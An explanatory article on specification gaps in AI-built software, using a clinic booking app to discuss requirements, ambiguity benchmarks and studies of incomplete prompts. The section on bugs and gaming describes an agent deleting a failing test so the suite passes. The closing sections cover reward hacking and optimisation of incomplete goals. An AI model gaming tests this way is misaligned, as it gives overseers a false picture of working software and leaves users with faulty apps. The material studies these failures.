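# Specification gaps in AI-generated software

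## What a specification gap is

A specification gap is the difference between the requirements a person states when asking for software and the requirements the software must meet to serve that person's purpose. These gaps have existed for as long as people have commissioned software, but AI has changed who asks for it and who checks the result. A person who cannot program can now describe an application in a sentence or two to a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and changes software through tools with little human help. They can publish the application online that same afternoon, often without anyone having read the code.

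Take the owner of a small clinic who has never written a program. The owner types "build an app where my clients can book appointments" and some minutes later has a calendar on the screen. The owner picks a free time, enters an invented name, watches the booking appear, asks for a different shade of green and publishes the app. The request contained one requirement, that clients can book. It left out at least three others:

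- Clients must not see each other's records.
- The app must not sell one slot twice, even when two clients press the button in the same second.
- Bookings must survive an update to the app.

The owner would immediately agree to each of these three requirements if somebody raised it, and might be puzzled that it needed raising. But the trial run gave no reason to raise them, because with one user, one booking and no update, an app that meets all three looks the same as an app that meets none.

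### The parts of a web application

The clinic's app will almost certainly be a web application, a program people use through a browser. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications that AI agents had written almost entirely, and 8,695 (96%) were web applications.

The frontend is the part that runs in the client's browser, including the calendar, the buttons and the form for a name and phone number. The backend is a program on a server that the owner typically rents from a hosting company and never sees. It receives messages from browsers, applies the rules in its code and sends back answers. It stores lasting records in a database, which for the clinic might hold one table of clients and another of appointments. A login lets the backend identify who is sending a message. Deployment makes the application available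 to real users, usually at a public web address.

When a client taps ten o'clock on Tuesday, the frontend sends a message to the backend. The backend checks the login, looks in the database to see whether the slot is free, writes a new row and returns a confirmation, which the frontend displays. The clinic's three missing requirements all depend on the backend, but the owner saw only the frontend when trying out the app. Privacy needs more than a login, which establishes who a person is. Separate rules, known as access control, must determine what that person may read. Double sales can occur if the backend handles a second booking between checking the slot and writing the row. Whether bookings survive an update depends on where the app stores them and what the update does to that store.

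### Vibe coding and its spread

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code without reading it. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term in a post of 2 February 2025. He described accepting every change the tool proposed without reading the edits, and pasting error messages back in without comment until the errors went away. He called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025), an early study of the practice, starts from his post.

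Deng and colleagues separate vibe coding from AI-assisted programming, in which a developer still designs the software and reviews the code. In practice the two overlap. Sarkar and Drosos watched about eight and a half hours of video of programmers who called their work vibe coding but still skimmed the code and sometimes edited it by hand. The clinic owner cannot read the code, and so fits Karpathy's description better than many of the programmers who adopted the term.

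Most of the usage figures here are self-reported by one company, Lovable, whose Swedish platform builds applications from plain-language descriptions. Deng and colleagues cite its report of more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. Verna (2026), the person responsible for the company's growth, reported in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that by November users were starting 1.2 million projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, and that applications built on the platform drew more than a billion visits a month. Most of the builders resemble the clinic owner. Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, reported company data from June in which 80% were non-technical and eight in ten users planned to make money from what they built. Constantin (2026), in *Now you can have an agent navigate it*, reported a co-founder's statement that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 also use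 Lovable, often because employees found it themselves.

Not every new project becomes a public application. Deng and colleagues found that 984 of the 8,695 web applications in their sample, about 11%, were open to the public. They included only repositories with some documentation and at least ten commits, so the share among all projects, including abandoned experiments, may well be lower. Even if the share were 3%, Lovable's weekly total would yield about 36,000 new public applications.

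### True, stated and inferred requirements

Engineers commonly sort requirements into functional and non-functional ones. *Chapter 1* of SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, defines functional requirements as those that describe the functions the software is to execute, such as letting a client book a time. Non-functional requirements are conditions on how the software does its work, such as security, speed, accessibility or the durability of data. Keeping bookings intact through an update is a non-functional requirement, and engineers usually count the privacy of client records as one too, under security.

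The boundary between functional and non-functional requirements is not firm. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) treats as functional a theatre booking system customer's requirement that seats should not be double-booked, which is nearly the same as the clinic's rule. He also counts response times and precisely stated safety properties as functional, and holds that people exclude them only because they are hard to formalise. So users can forget functions as well as conditions, as the clinic owner did.

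A different division of requirements, based on who knows what, matters more for the specification gap. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) developed it for a benchmark of AI agents. The true requirements are everything that must hold for the software to do what the user needs, whether or not anyone has put it into words. The stated requirements are what the request contains or plainly entails. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones, based on the request and anything else it can inspect. The specification gap is the difference between the stated and true requirements. The user's understanding may be mistaken as well as incomplete, so a request can include things that the task does not need or that work against it.

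In their running example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the reply lost, so a plain retry would charge customers twice. An agent that reads the records can infer the requirement that each order be charged exactly once, though the user never mentioned it.

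Liu and colleagues name the two ways an agent can respond. In literal execution, the agent treats the request as the complete specification and infers no requirements beyond those stated. In outcome alignment, the agent meets the true requirements even though the request states only part of them.

The clinic's app is harder than the shop in one respect, because the agent starts from an empty folder with no payment records to read. It has only one sentence and what it learned in training about clinics, bookings and the web. The definitions also fit this case slightly less well. In the benchmark, the project fixes every true requirement before the work begins. For a new application, the way the clinic works, the law on health data and the behaviour of networks fix many requirements just as firmly, but some are still open. For example, the owner has not yet decided whether a client may cancel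 an hour beforehand, so the agent cannot infer the answer and someone has to make that decision.

### The product formula

Liu and colleagues turn the definitions into a short piece of mathematics. Let x stand for the finished software, including its code, its data and its behaviour when it runs. Each true requirement is a yes-or-no test on x, written rᵢ(x), which equals 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it does not. The outcome is the product of all the tests:

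U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

The product is 1 if every requirement holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the clinic's hosting platform happens to store the database separately from the code, so updates don't affect the data, but the agent did nothing about privacy or simultaneous bookings.

| Requirement | In the request? | Test on the finished app | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁: a client can book a free time | yes | book a slot and look for it in the calendar | 1 |
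| r₂: a client sees only their own records | no | log in as one client and ask the backend for another's booking | 0 |
| r₃: one slot never goes to two clients | no | send two bookings for one slot at the same moment | 0 |
| r₄: bookings survive an update | no | change the app, publish it again and count the bookings | 1 |

The outcome is 1 × 0 × 0 × 1 = 0. If the agent later fixes the double bookings, the outcome is still 0, because clients can still read one another's records. When the owner tried the app, they tested only r₁. The product over the stated requirements alone is 1, so the owner was right to be satisfied on those requirements, even though the app fails when all the requirements are counted.

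Because the probabilities multiply, the chance of meeting every requirement also falls quickly as the list grows. Suppose an application has ten unstated requirements and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. This figure is only an illustration, since real requirements are not independent, and an agent that overlooks one security rule is likely to overlook others. But it shows how an agent can guess nearly every requirement correctly and still deliver a faulty application most of the time.

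Because the product treats all failures alike, a requirement belongs on the list only if the software cannot serve its purpose without it. A mere preference about speed stays off, since otherwise a page that loads half a second too slowly would count as heavily as a leak of medical notes. Where speed does matter, someone has to choose a threshold for what counts as fast enough, and that choice is partly a matter of judgement. The fraction of requirements met is more informative than the product for comparing two imperfect applications, but it can mislead the clinic about whether its app is safe to open to clients. The app in the table should not be published, even though it meets half its requirements.

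### Bugs, gaming, refusal and the intent gap

A gap in the request does not always cause a fault in the software, because the agent may fill it. Faults can also occur without a gap. In an ordinary bug, the agent understood the requirement but wrote code that fails it. For example, the agent might write a check against double bookings but compare times in two different time zones, so that some clashes pass. Two clients would then turn up at ten o'clock, just as they would if the agent had never thought of the check. A bug is a failed test for a requirement that was among the agent's inferred requirements, whereas a failure due to the gap is a failed test for a requirement that was missing from them. Testing the code against the agent's own plan can expose the time-zone mistake, but not a rule that the plan lacks.

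Jackson made much the same distinction before coding agents existed. He counts the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine among the failures caused by fairly straightforward programming errors. He contrasts these with systems whose software satisfies its specification but still produces the wrong results, because nobody identified the true requirements correctly or because someone reasoned badly about the world around the machine.

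Specification gaming is another distinct fault, in which an agent exploits a flawed measure of success. If the owner's nephew tells the agent to keep working until all the automated tests pass, and the agent deletes the test that keeps failing, it has satisfied the measure but defeated its purpose. A specification gap can occur without any measure or exploitation, because an agent can carefully do exactly what the owner asked for and still leave the records open. The two faults can also occur together, since tests written from an incomplete request will miss the same requirements.

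Refusal is the easiest to distinguish from a specification gap. When an agent declines to build the app or handle health data, the owner can easily see what is missing, whereas a specification gap usually leaves the owner with software that appears to work.

The related term "intent gap" comes from *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), which defines it as the distance between what a user means and what a program does. Lahiri proposes to close the gap by translating intentions into specifications that a machine can check. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it might drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both readings fit the request, so a model that picks the more common one will sometimes miss what the user meant.

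The intent gap is wider than the specification gap in that it includes ordinary bugs, since a program with a time-zone mistake also departs from what the user meant. It is narrower in that it excludes cases where the user had no intention at all. Lahiri holds that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct, and that seems right for the list of numbers, because the user knows which answer they wanted. But the clinic owner had no view on what should happen when two messages reach a server at the same time, and couldn't have one until someone explained the situation. If true requirements include things the user has never thought about, asking users what they meant cannot be the only test of whether the software is right.

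### Domain knowledge, the missing term

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do, has a classical relation for this problem. It goes back to "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", which Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published in January 1997. In her own account of the paper, Zave stresses that requirements concern only the environment, meaning the part of the world into which the software goes. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) writes the relation as

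K, S ⊢ R

Here R is the set of requirements, K is domain knowledge and S is the specification. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page that takes its definitions from the 1997 paper, defines a requirement as a wish about the environment and domain knowledge as a statement of what is true there with or without the software. A specification is also a wish, but one that programmers can implement directly, and Jackson confines it to the interface between the software and the world. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from K and S together, with no further knowledge of the environment.

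*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) explains the relation with a traffic light. The requirement is that cars from crossing roads do not collide, and the specification is that the lights never show green in both directions at once. The requirement follows from the specification only if drivers obey the signals and their cars work, and those facts belong to K.

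The clinic has the same structure. Let R be the requirement that two clients never arrive for the same appointment, and let S be the specification that the app rejects any booking for a slot that is already taken. R follows from S only if every booking goes through the app. If the receptionist also takes bookings by telephone and writes them in a paper diary, two clients can arrive for the same appointment even though the software meets its specification. The owner knows about the diary, but the agent can find out only by asking. Other parts of K appear many times in a coding agent's training data, but the owner may never have heard of them. For example, two messages can reach a server within the same few milliseconds, and a stranger can send messages to the backend without opening the app's pages.

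The owner's sentence supplies only part of R in the relation. It leaves S to the agent and omits K. Leaving out S is fine, because customers have always left the specification to engineers. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* describes engineers receiving the requirements and using their expertise to find K and S. Omitting K causes trouble when the agent doesn't look for it, as a human engineer would have. Jackson regards describing the environment, and checking the description with people who know it, as a vital way to gain the understanding the work needs. An agent that starts building straight from the request skips that step and fills K with assumptions. Even if its specification entails the stated requirement under those assumptions, the clinic can still fail on everything the owner did not mention.

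The relation can show that a specification is sufficient, but, like the product formula, it cannot rank two sufficient specifications. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) calls the relation the widely accepted definition of the requirements problem, but objects that it contains no criteria for comparing solutions.

Facts that belong in K often look irrelevant until something goes wrong. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* uses the running example of a car whose handbrake releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver then wants to set off. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. A handbrake designer has no obvious reason to think about air conditioning, and a customer who asks for an automatic handbrake has even less.

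van Lamsweerde also singles out a kind of assumption that he calls an expectation: a rule for people's behaviour that the software relies on and cannot enforce. The clinic's app relies on one, that the receptionist will enter every telephone booking in the app. The agent cannot put that into code. The owner has to tell the receptionist, and can do so only after learning that the app depends on it.

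## How requirements go missing from a request

A true requirement can fail to reach a coding agent in five ways. These differ in who has the missing information, which largely determines whether the agent could get it by asking the user.

| Route | Example from the clinic | Could a question recover the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| The words have several readings | "Text clients with a booking on Monday" | Yes, once the agent notices the other reading |
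| The user takes the point for granted | Clients must not see each other's records | Yes, if the question is specific |
| The user does not know the requirement exists | Two clients may press the button in the same second | Only if the question explains the situation |
| The user is wrong about the cause of a problem | The owner blames missing confirmations on mistyped addresses | Rarely, because the answer repeats the mistake |
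| The user asks for something that defeats their own purpose | "Get rid of the passwords, clients keep forgetting them" | Only if the agent explains the consequence |

### Words with several readings

If the owner types "text clients with a booking on Monday", the app could either send the texts on Monday or text the clients whose appointments are on Monday. The owner probably noticed only the meaning they intended.

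Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define when such wording matters to a program. Let I(R) be the set of plausible interpretations of a request R, and let Fᵢ(x) be the output that interpretation i requires for an input x. The request is ambiguous when

∃ i, j ∈ I(R), ∃ x : Fᵢ(x) ≠ Fⱼ(x)

A request is ambiguous only if two plausible readings of it lead to different outputs on at least one input. A request to total the week's bookings is unambiguous under this test because a program gets the same total whether it counts by day or by client.

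Lahiri illustrates the intent gap with a request to remove duplicates from a list. Yang and colleagues also use this example, but their version adds that the remaining numbers should stay in their original order. They compare the same two readings as Lahiri. A third possible reading is to keep the last copy of each number.

| Reading | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
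| Drop every repeated number | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Keep the first copy | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Keep the last copy | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |

All three readings give the same answer for a list without repeats. The middle list shows whether a program drops every copy of a repeated number, but only a list like the last one shows whether it keeps the first copy or the last. A user who tries the program on one or two lists can easily approve the wrong reading.

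Yang and colleagues distinguish four types of ambiguity by the source of the extra reading.

| Type | Source | Their example | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | one word | "pattern": a literal piece of text, or a search expression with wildcards | "old clients": elderly ones, or former ones |
| Syntactic | the grammar of the sentence | "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it": the sorted list, or the original | "text clients with a booking on Monday" |
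| Semantic | the meaning of a phrase | removing "duplicate occurrences" | "a day before": 24 hours earlier, or any time on the previous date |
| Vagueness | a missing detail | "the product of the digits": all the digits, or only some | "charge for late cancellations": how late? |

Vagueness overlaps with omission. In the digits example, the request is for "the product of the digits", but the intended program multiplies only the odd ones. For 3526, it returns 15, while a program that multiplies all the digits returns 180. Few readers would think to leave out the even digits, because the request omits the word "odd".

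### The Orchid benchmark

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called Orchid to measure how much ambiguity matters when a model writes code. It uses 1,304 short programming tasks from two older benchmarks, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, and each task asks for a single function. A set of AI agents rewrote every clear description four times, once for each of four types of ambiguity, producing 5,216 variants. One agent inserted the ambiguity, another judged whether the result sounded natural and could change the program, and another wrote out the competing readings. Human experts then spent more than 246 hours checking and revising 1,312 of the variants, but did not review the other 3,904.

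Six models each wrote five programs for every description, whether clear or ambiguous: GPT-4 (released in March 2023), CodeLlama-34B (August 2023), Claude 3.5 (June 2024), Qwen-2.5-Coder (September 2024), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). All six are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

On average, the chance that a single program passed all its tests fell by 7.22 percentage points when the description was ambiguous, a relative fall of about 16%. GPT-4 accounts for much of this, and without it the published changes average a fall of only about 4 points. On the BigCodeBench tasks, GPT-4 lost 27 to 32 points under each of the four types of ambiguity, while no other model lost more than about 10. The similarity of GPT-4's losses across types suggests that something besides ambiguity affected it on those tasks. Claude 3.5's losses varied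 more by type. On the HumanEval+ tasks, it lost 31 points to syntactic ambiguity and about 2 to semantic ambiguity.

The tests come from the original tasks, so they fail any program that follows a different reading, even a plausible one. A lower score therefore means that a model's programs matched the original author's meaning less often, though the code may still be good.

Ambiguity also made the models less consistent. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of programs written for the same description and counted how often their test results differed. On the HumanEval+ tasks, ambiguity raised the share of differing pairs from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3. An owner who gave one of these models the same ambiguous sentence twice could well have received two apps that behaved differently. The effect was smaller between programs from different models. On the hand-checked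 BigCodeBench tasks, those pairs differed 51% of the time when the description was clear and 57% when it was ambiguous, so most of that disagreement has some other cause, such as ordinary bugs.

Yang and colleagues asked five of the models, all except DeepSeek-R1, whether each description was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged at least 94% of the ambiguous descriptions of each type. But only about half of the descriptions it flagged were ambiguous, which is the precision it would have achieved by flagging everything. The other models' precision was similar or worse in most tests.

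The models noticed ambiguity more often than they found its source. On the hand-checked BigCodeBench tasks with syntactic ambiguity, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% as ambiguous but identified the ambiguous words in only 25%, including the 17% where it also offered possible readings or a way to clarify. The models did better with semantic ambiguity. In the same set, DeepSeek-V3 offered readings or a clarification for 63% of the semantically ambiguous descriptions.

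If asked, the owner could easily say whether the texts should go out on Monday, but an agent must first notice that the wording can be read two ways. An agent as bad as these models at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones would also ask about many requests that were already clear.

### What the user takes for granted

Orchid leaves out what linguists call pragmatic ambiguity, which involves implied intentions and assumptions. Yang and colleagues reason that it rarely appears in a request for a single function. It is very common in requests for whole applications, such as the clinic owner's. The owner did not write that clients must not read each other's records, because the owner assumed that any clinic works that way.

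In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained why people leave things unsaid. He held that speakers and listeners normally cooperate, which includes giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more. He compared this to two people mending a car. If one needs four screws, they expect the other to hand over four, rather than two or six.

Listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker left unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver can conclude that, as far as the passer-by knows, the garage is open and has petrol, since the remark would otherwise be useless. The driver infers this from the words, the situation and some background knowledge about garages. Grice adds that both people must have this information and be able to assume that the other has it too.

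A developer who had already built booking systems for three clinics would meet that condition. The owner could ask for "an app where my clients can book" and safely leave out privacy, and mentioning it might even sound slightly insulting. An owner who makes the same request to a coding agent has much less reason for confidence. The agent probably has the background knowledge, because its training data contains plenty about clinics and medical privacy, but the owner cannot tell which parts of that knowledge it will apply to the code. A human developer who had missed the point would also be likely to reveal it by asking an odd question in the first week, whereas the agent may hand over a finished app within minutes.

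Even experts leave out requirements they know well. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them do a coding task with an AI assistant. The tasks did not mention security. None of the 14 mentioned it in their first prompt, even though they had just discussed it in the interview. (One passage of the paper puts the number who left it out at 12.) Only two later caught a security problem the task had not spelled out. One saw that the generated code let any user edit any other user's profile, and the other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained.

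Grice's account explains only part of this result. Some of the engineers may have trusted the assistant to fill in the obvious, but Bappy and colleagues argue that they asked for something that worked and expected to check its security when they reviewed it. The low stakes of a research session may also have contributed, since one engineer was satisfied with output he said he would not accept at work. The clinic owner cannot review the code later, so whether a requirement missing from the prompt is met depends on the agent.

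An agent can easily recover a requirement that the user has taken for granted by asking a specific question about it. If the agent asks whether clients should see each other's bookings, the owner will say no without thinking. A general question such as "is there anything else?" works much less well, because the owner left the requirement out as too obvious to mention.

### Tacit knowledge and knowing it on sight

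Some knowledge is hard to put into words even when somebody asks for it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that people can recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Similarly, the clinic's receptionist may leave a little room in the diary after certain clients without ever having thought of this as a rule. An app that fills every gap would then make the clinic run late each afternoon.

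Requirements engineers have long struggled to uncover what customers know but do not mention. In a 2013 review of methods for eliciting requirements, Alistair Sutcliffe and Pete Sawyer sorted requirements by how much people know about them and named tacit knowledge as an outstanding problem for the field. Interviews alone do not solve it, because customers can only report what comes to mind. An engineer designing appointment software might spend a morning beside the receptionist, notice the gaps in the diary and ask about them. A coding agent could find some of the same gaps by studying a few months of past appointments, if the owner thought to supply them.

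Users may also recognise what they want only when they see it. In 2000 the software engineer Barry Boehm called this IKIWISI, short for "I'll know it when I see it". Prototypes are the traditional remedy, and coding agents have made them very easy to build. The vibe coding sessions that Sarkar and Drosos studied contain several examples. One developer realised only by testing a chat application that it needed a stop button, and another noticed a missing login button while reviewing the output.

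Seeing a result can also lead a user to settle for the wrong thing. In another session, a developer wanted historical exchange rates for a range of dates but didn't mention the range. The AI produced a date picker for a single day, and the developer accepted it as good enough. When the developer later asked explicitly for a date range in another part of the application, the new code still fetched a single day, which the developer blamed on the earlier choice. Sarkar and Drosos use the term "context momentum" for the way existing code influences what the AI builds next. This effect can make an omission harder to correct after the user has accepted the first version.

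A prototype would soon show the owner that a cancel button is missing, but it would not reveal the gaps in the backend, as the clinic's trial run showed.

### What the user does not know

The owner had privacy in mind in some sense and would have mentioned it if asked, but had no view on simultaneous bookings. Fred Brooks, who managed development of IBM's System/360 software, observed in "No Silver Bullet" (1987) that clients usually do not know which questions they must answer.

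A question can still recover the requirement, but it has to supply most of the information. An owner who is asked "Do you have any concurrency requirements?" will be confused or guess. Asking "If two people try to book the same slot at once, should one of them be told that it has gone?" will get the right answer, because it describes the situation in terms the owner understands. The agent can write that question only if it already knows about the danger, and in that case it could often just prevent double bookings without asking. Questions are worth asking when the owner has a real choice to make, such as whether the client who misses out on the slot should join a waiting list.

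Liu and colleagues build this limit into their benchmark. When an agent asks a question, the simulated user answers from its current, partial understanding of the task. They contrast this with several earlier benchmarks in which the simulated user holds every requirement and supplies whatever the agent asks for. Those benchmarks fairly test whether an agent can recover what a user knows but has not said, but they provide little evidence about requirements the user has never heard of.

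### What the user wrongly believes

Suppose the clinic's email service stops sending after a hundred messages a day, so clients who book in the evening get no confirmation. When some of them complain, the owner concludes that they are mistyping their addresses and asks the agent to add a second box where clients enter the address again. Even if the agent builds the box perfectly, evening clients will still get no confirmation, and booking will take a little longer.

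The request in this case contains misinformation as well as a gap. The same is true of the online shop example in the earlier discussion of true requirements, where the user wrongly believed that a timed-out payment had not gone through. Liu and colleagues deliberately write such mistakes into some of their tasks. In one, the user proposes splitting a piece of database code at every comma, although some quoted values in the code contain commas.

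Asking the owner to confirm the request does not help, because the owner believes the addresses are wrong and will say so. It works better to ask what the owner has observed, such as which clients missed their emails and when they booked. The answers may show that these clients all booked in the evening. The email service's log would show this more directly. When the owner is wrong about a cause, the evidence is usually in the project, and an agent that can read the log needs the owner's opinion less.

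### Requests that defeat their own purpose

The owner wants clients to manage their own appointments easily, but they keep forgetting their passwords, so the owner asks the agent to remove the login and let people open their bookings by entering a phone number. Anybody who knows a client's number can then read and cancel that client's appointments.

The owner is right that clients forget passwords but wrong about what the proposed solution would do. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, call the general case a security–functionality conflict and attribute it largely to users' limited awareness of secure coding. One of their examples is a request to turn off certificate validation, which checks that a program has connected to the right server. Turning it off removes an annoying error message but also lets an impostor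 pose as the server.

Adding the missing requirement to the request does not fully resolve such a conflict. Ma and colleagues gave models from 2025 risky requests, then the same requests reworded with security guidance. The guidance helped overall but was least reliable for requests of this kind, where up to 19% of outputs went from secure to vulnerable after the rewording.

If the agent only asks "are you sure you want to remove the login?", the owner will probably say yes. The agent has to explain what would happen without the login, and preferably offer another way to reach the same goal, such as sending a one-time code to the client's phone. An owner who understands the risk might still reasonably accept it, for example if they run a weekly gardening club, and the request would then be an informed choice with nothing missing.

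### Omissions in recorded sessions

The best available figures on how often requests are incomplete come from working developers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, containing more than 229,000 user prompts. The developers had opted in to a tool that logs their sessions publicly. Liu and colleagues had human annotators read a random sample of 100 sessions, which averaged about 17 user messages each.

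Annotators judged the first instruction incomplete in 56% of the 100 sessions, meaning that important requirements about the task's scope, implementation, verification or delivery came up only later. Sampling error alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 66%.

The annotators also examined the useful requirements that users added later in those incomplete sessions, leaving out messages such as "continue" or "yes". They judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of these additions before the user stated them, and that the other 48% had to come from the user. These judgments assumed that the agent could use everything in the session up to that point, including error messages and the results of earlier attempts. The share it could have inferred at the start, from only the first instruction and the existing code, is therefore probably lower.

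The method detects only omissions that somebody noticed. If a developer forgot about access control and never came back to it, the annotators would have had no later message to count and could have marked the session complete. The true share of incomplete instructions may well be higher than 56%.

These developers differed from the clinic owner in ways that matter for both numbers. They had existing projects, with code and records from which an agent could infer what they wanted, while the clinic's agent starts with an empty folder. They were also demanding. When Baumann and colleagues sorted the sessions by user behaviour, the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. This type was the most common even in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code. The clinic owner would probably leave more out of the first instruction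 and notice fewer of the omissions later.

### What non-programmers write

Direct evidence on the wording of non-programmers' prompts is thin. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) offers the closest comparison, a survey of 162 people who vibe code, divided equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. Professionals reported giving the AI richer context, such as data, examples and files, and going back and forth with it more. Non-developers more often left all the code to the AI. They were also the only group in which anyone reported never checking the code before use, so omissions in their prompts are less likely to be noticed.

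Fawzy and colleagues relied on people's accounts of their own habits and did not collect prompts. The boundaries between their groups were also imprecise. Of the 96 people whose answers they could match across two questionnaires about four weeks apart, 25 reported a different level of experience the second time.

*Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced computing students wrote vaguer prompts, while more advanced students wrote specific ones that referred to the code. Computing students still know far more about software than the clinic owner does. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an analysis of livestreamed vibe coding in which one non-professional pasted in 31 error messages in a row as prompts. An error message gives the agent something to fix but no new information about what the user needs.

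Some non-programmers do much better. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a teacher who wrote a specification document, in Romanian, for an app to manage school trips. She had Google's AI Studio build the app from the document, then tested it and had its bugs corrected. Her document could include what she and her colleagues knew about running a school trip, including much of what a user might otherwise take for granted, but not requirements she had never heard of.

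## Why pursuing the stated request can harm what was left unstated

Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want, suggests that an agent working hard towards a stated goal may damage whatever the goal leaves out. A gap in a request need not cause harm, however, because the agent may fill it.

The argument has three premises:

- The stated goal covers only some of what matters to the user.
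- Everything else that matters draws on the same limited resources, such as time or computation.
- The agent keeps improving the stated goal for as long as it can.

If all three hold, the agent will take resources away from everything the goal omits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some variables, an optimising system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is harmful if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

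### Ten units of effort

Suppose the clinic's agent has 10 units of effort to divide between visible features, f, and security, s. The true value of the app is

V = √f + √s, where f + s = 10

The square roots represent diminishing returns. The first unit spent on features adds 1 to the value, but the tenth adds only 0.16.

| Features (f) | Security (s) | Stated goal (√f) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
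| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An agent told only about features puts all 10 units of effort into them, and the app's value is 3.16. Splitting the effort evenly between features and what was left unstated gives 4.47, the highest value possible. If the agent starts with one unit on features and gradually moves the rest there, the app gets better until the split is even and then gets worse. The features improve the whole time, so an owner who watches only them gets no warning. Nearly two-thirds of the drop from 4.47 to 3.16 comes from moving the last unit.

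With a larger budget of 40 units, the owner still loses 29% of the possible value, because an agent that pursues only the stated request reaches 6.32 and an even split would reach 8.94. But 6.32 is more than a balanced agent could reach with 10 units. In this example, a stronger agent with an incomplete goal leaves the owner better off than a weaker agent with a complete one, because security cannot fall below zero.

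### When the harm has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete goal does unlimited harm. In its model, a person's utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. A state s of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Once the world reaches that limit, improving one attribute means giving up some of another. The agent receives a goal that depends on only J of the L attributes and maximizes it.

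The paper's first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the agent could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, so it would not yet have settled.

The lowest possible value might still be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which it is not. For every level of utility u, the set of states

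{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually have this effect. In addition, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed incomplete goal eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is. Without compactness the guarantee fails, because some incomplete goals then leave the agent a path along which utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

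Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but tells the system to optimize only two of the four. Whichever two the designer picks, total utility rises at first, then falls, and eventually turns negative.

The square-root example does not meet the second condition, because effort on security cannot fall below zero. A real clinic might meet it, because a leak of medical notes could easily cost the clinic more than online booking ever earned.

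Both the theorem and the example assume an agent that cares only about its stated goal. Wang and Huang (2026) relax this assumption in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, an agent gives each unevaluated quality 1 − λ times its true weight, where λ measures how far evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. They prove that the agent always puts too little effort into those qualities, but the resulting loss in value can be small. If λ is 0.5 in the clinic's example, so that security counts half as much as it should, the agent splits its effort 8 to 2 and reaches a value of 4.24, 5% below the best possible.

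In one of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, the agent leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it, so any gain in the stated goal is a real gain. That would suit a change to a working app, but in a new app it would leave security at zero. It is also hard to do when nobody has a list of the attributes.

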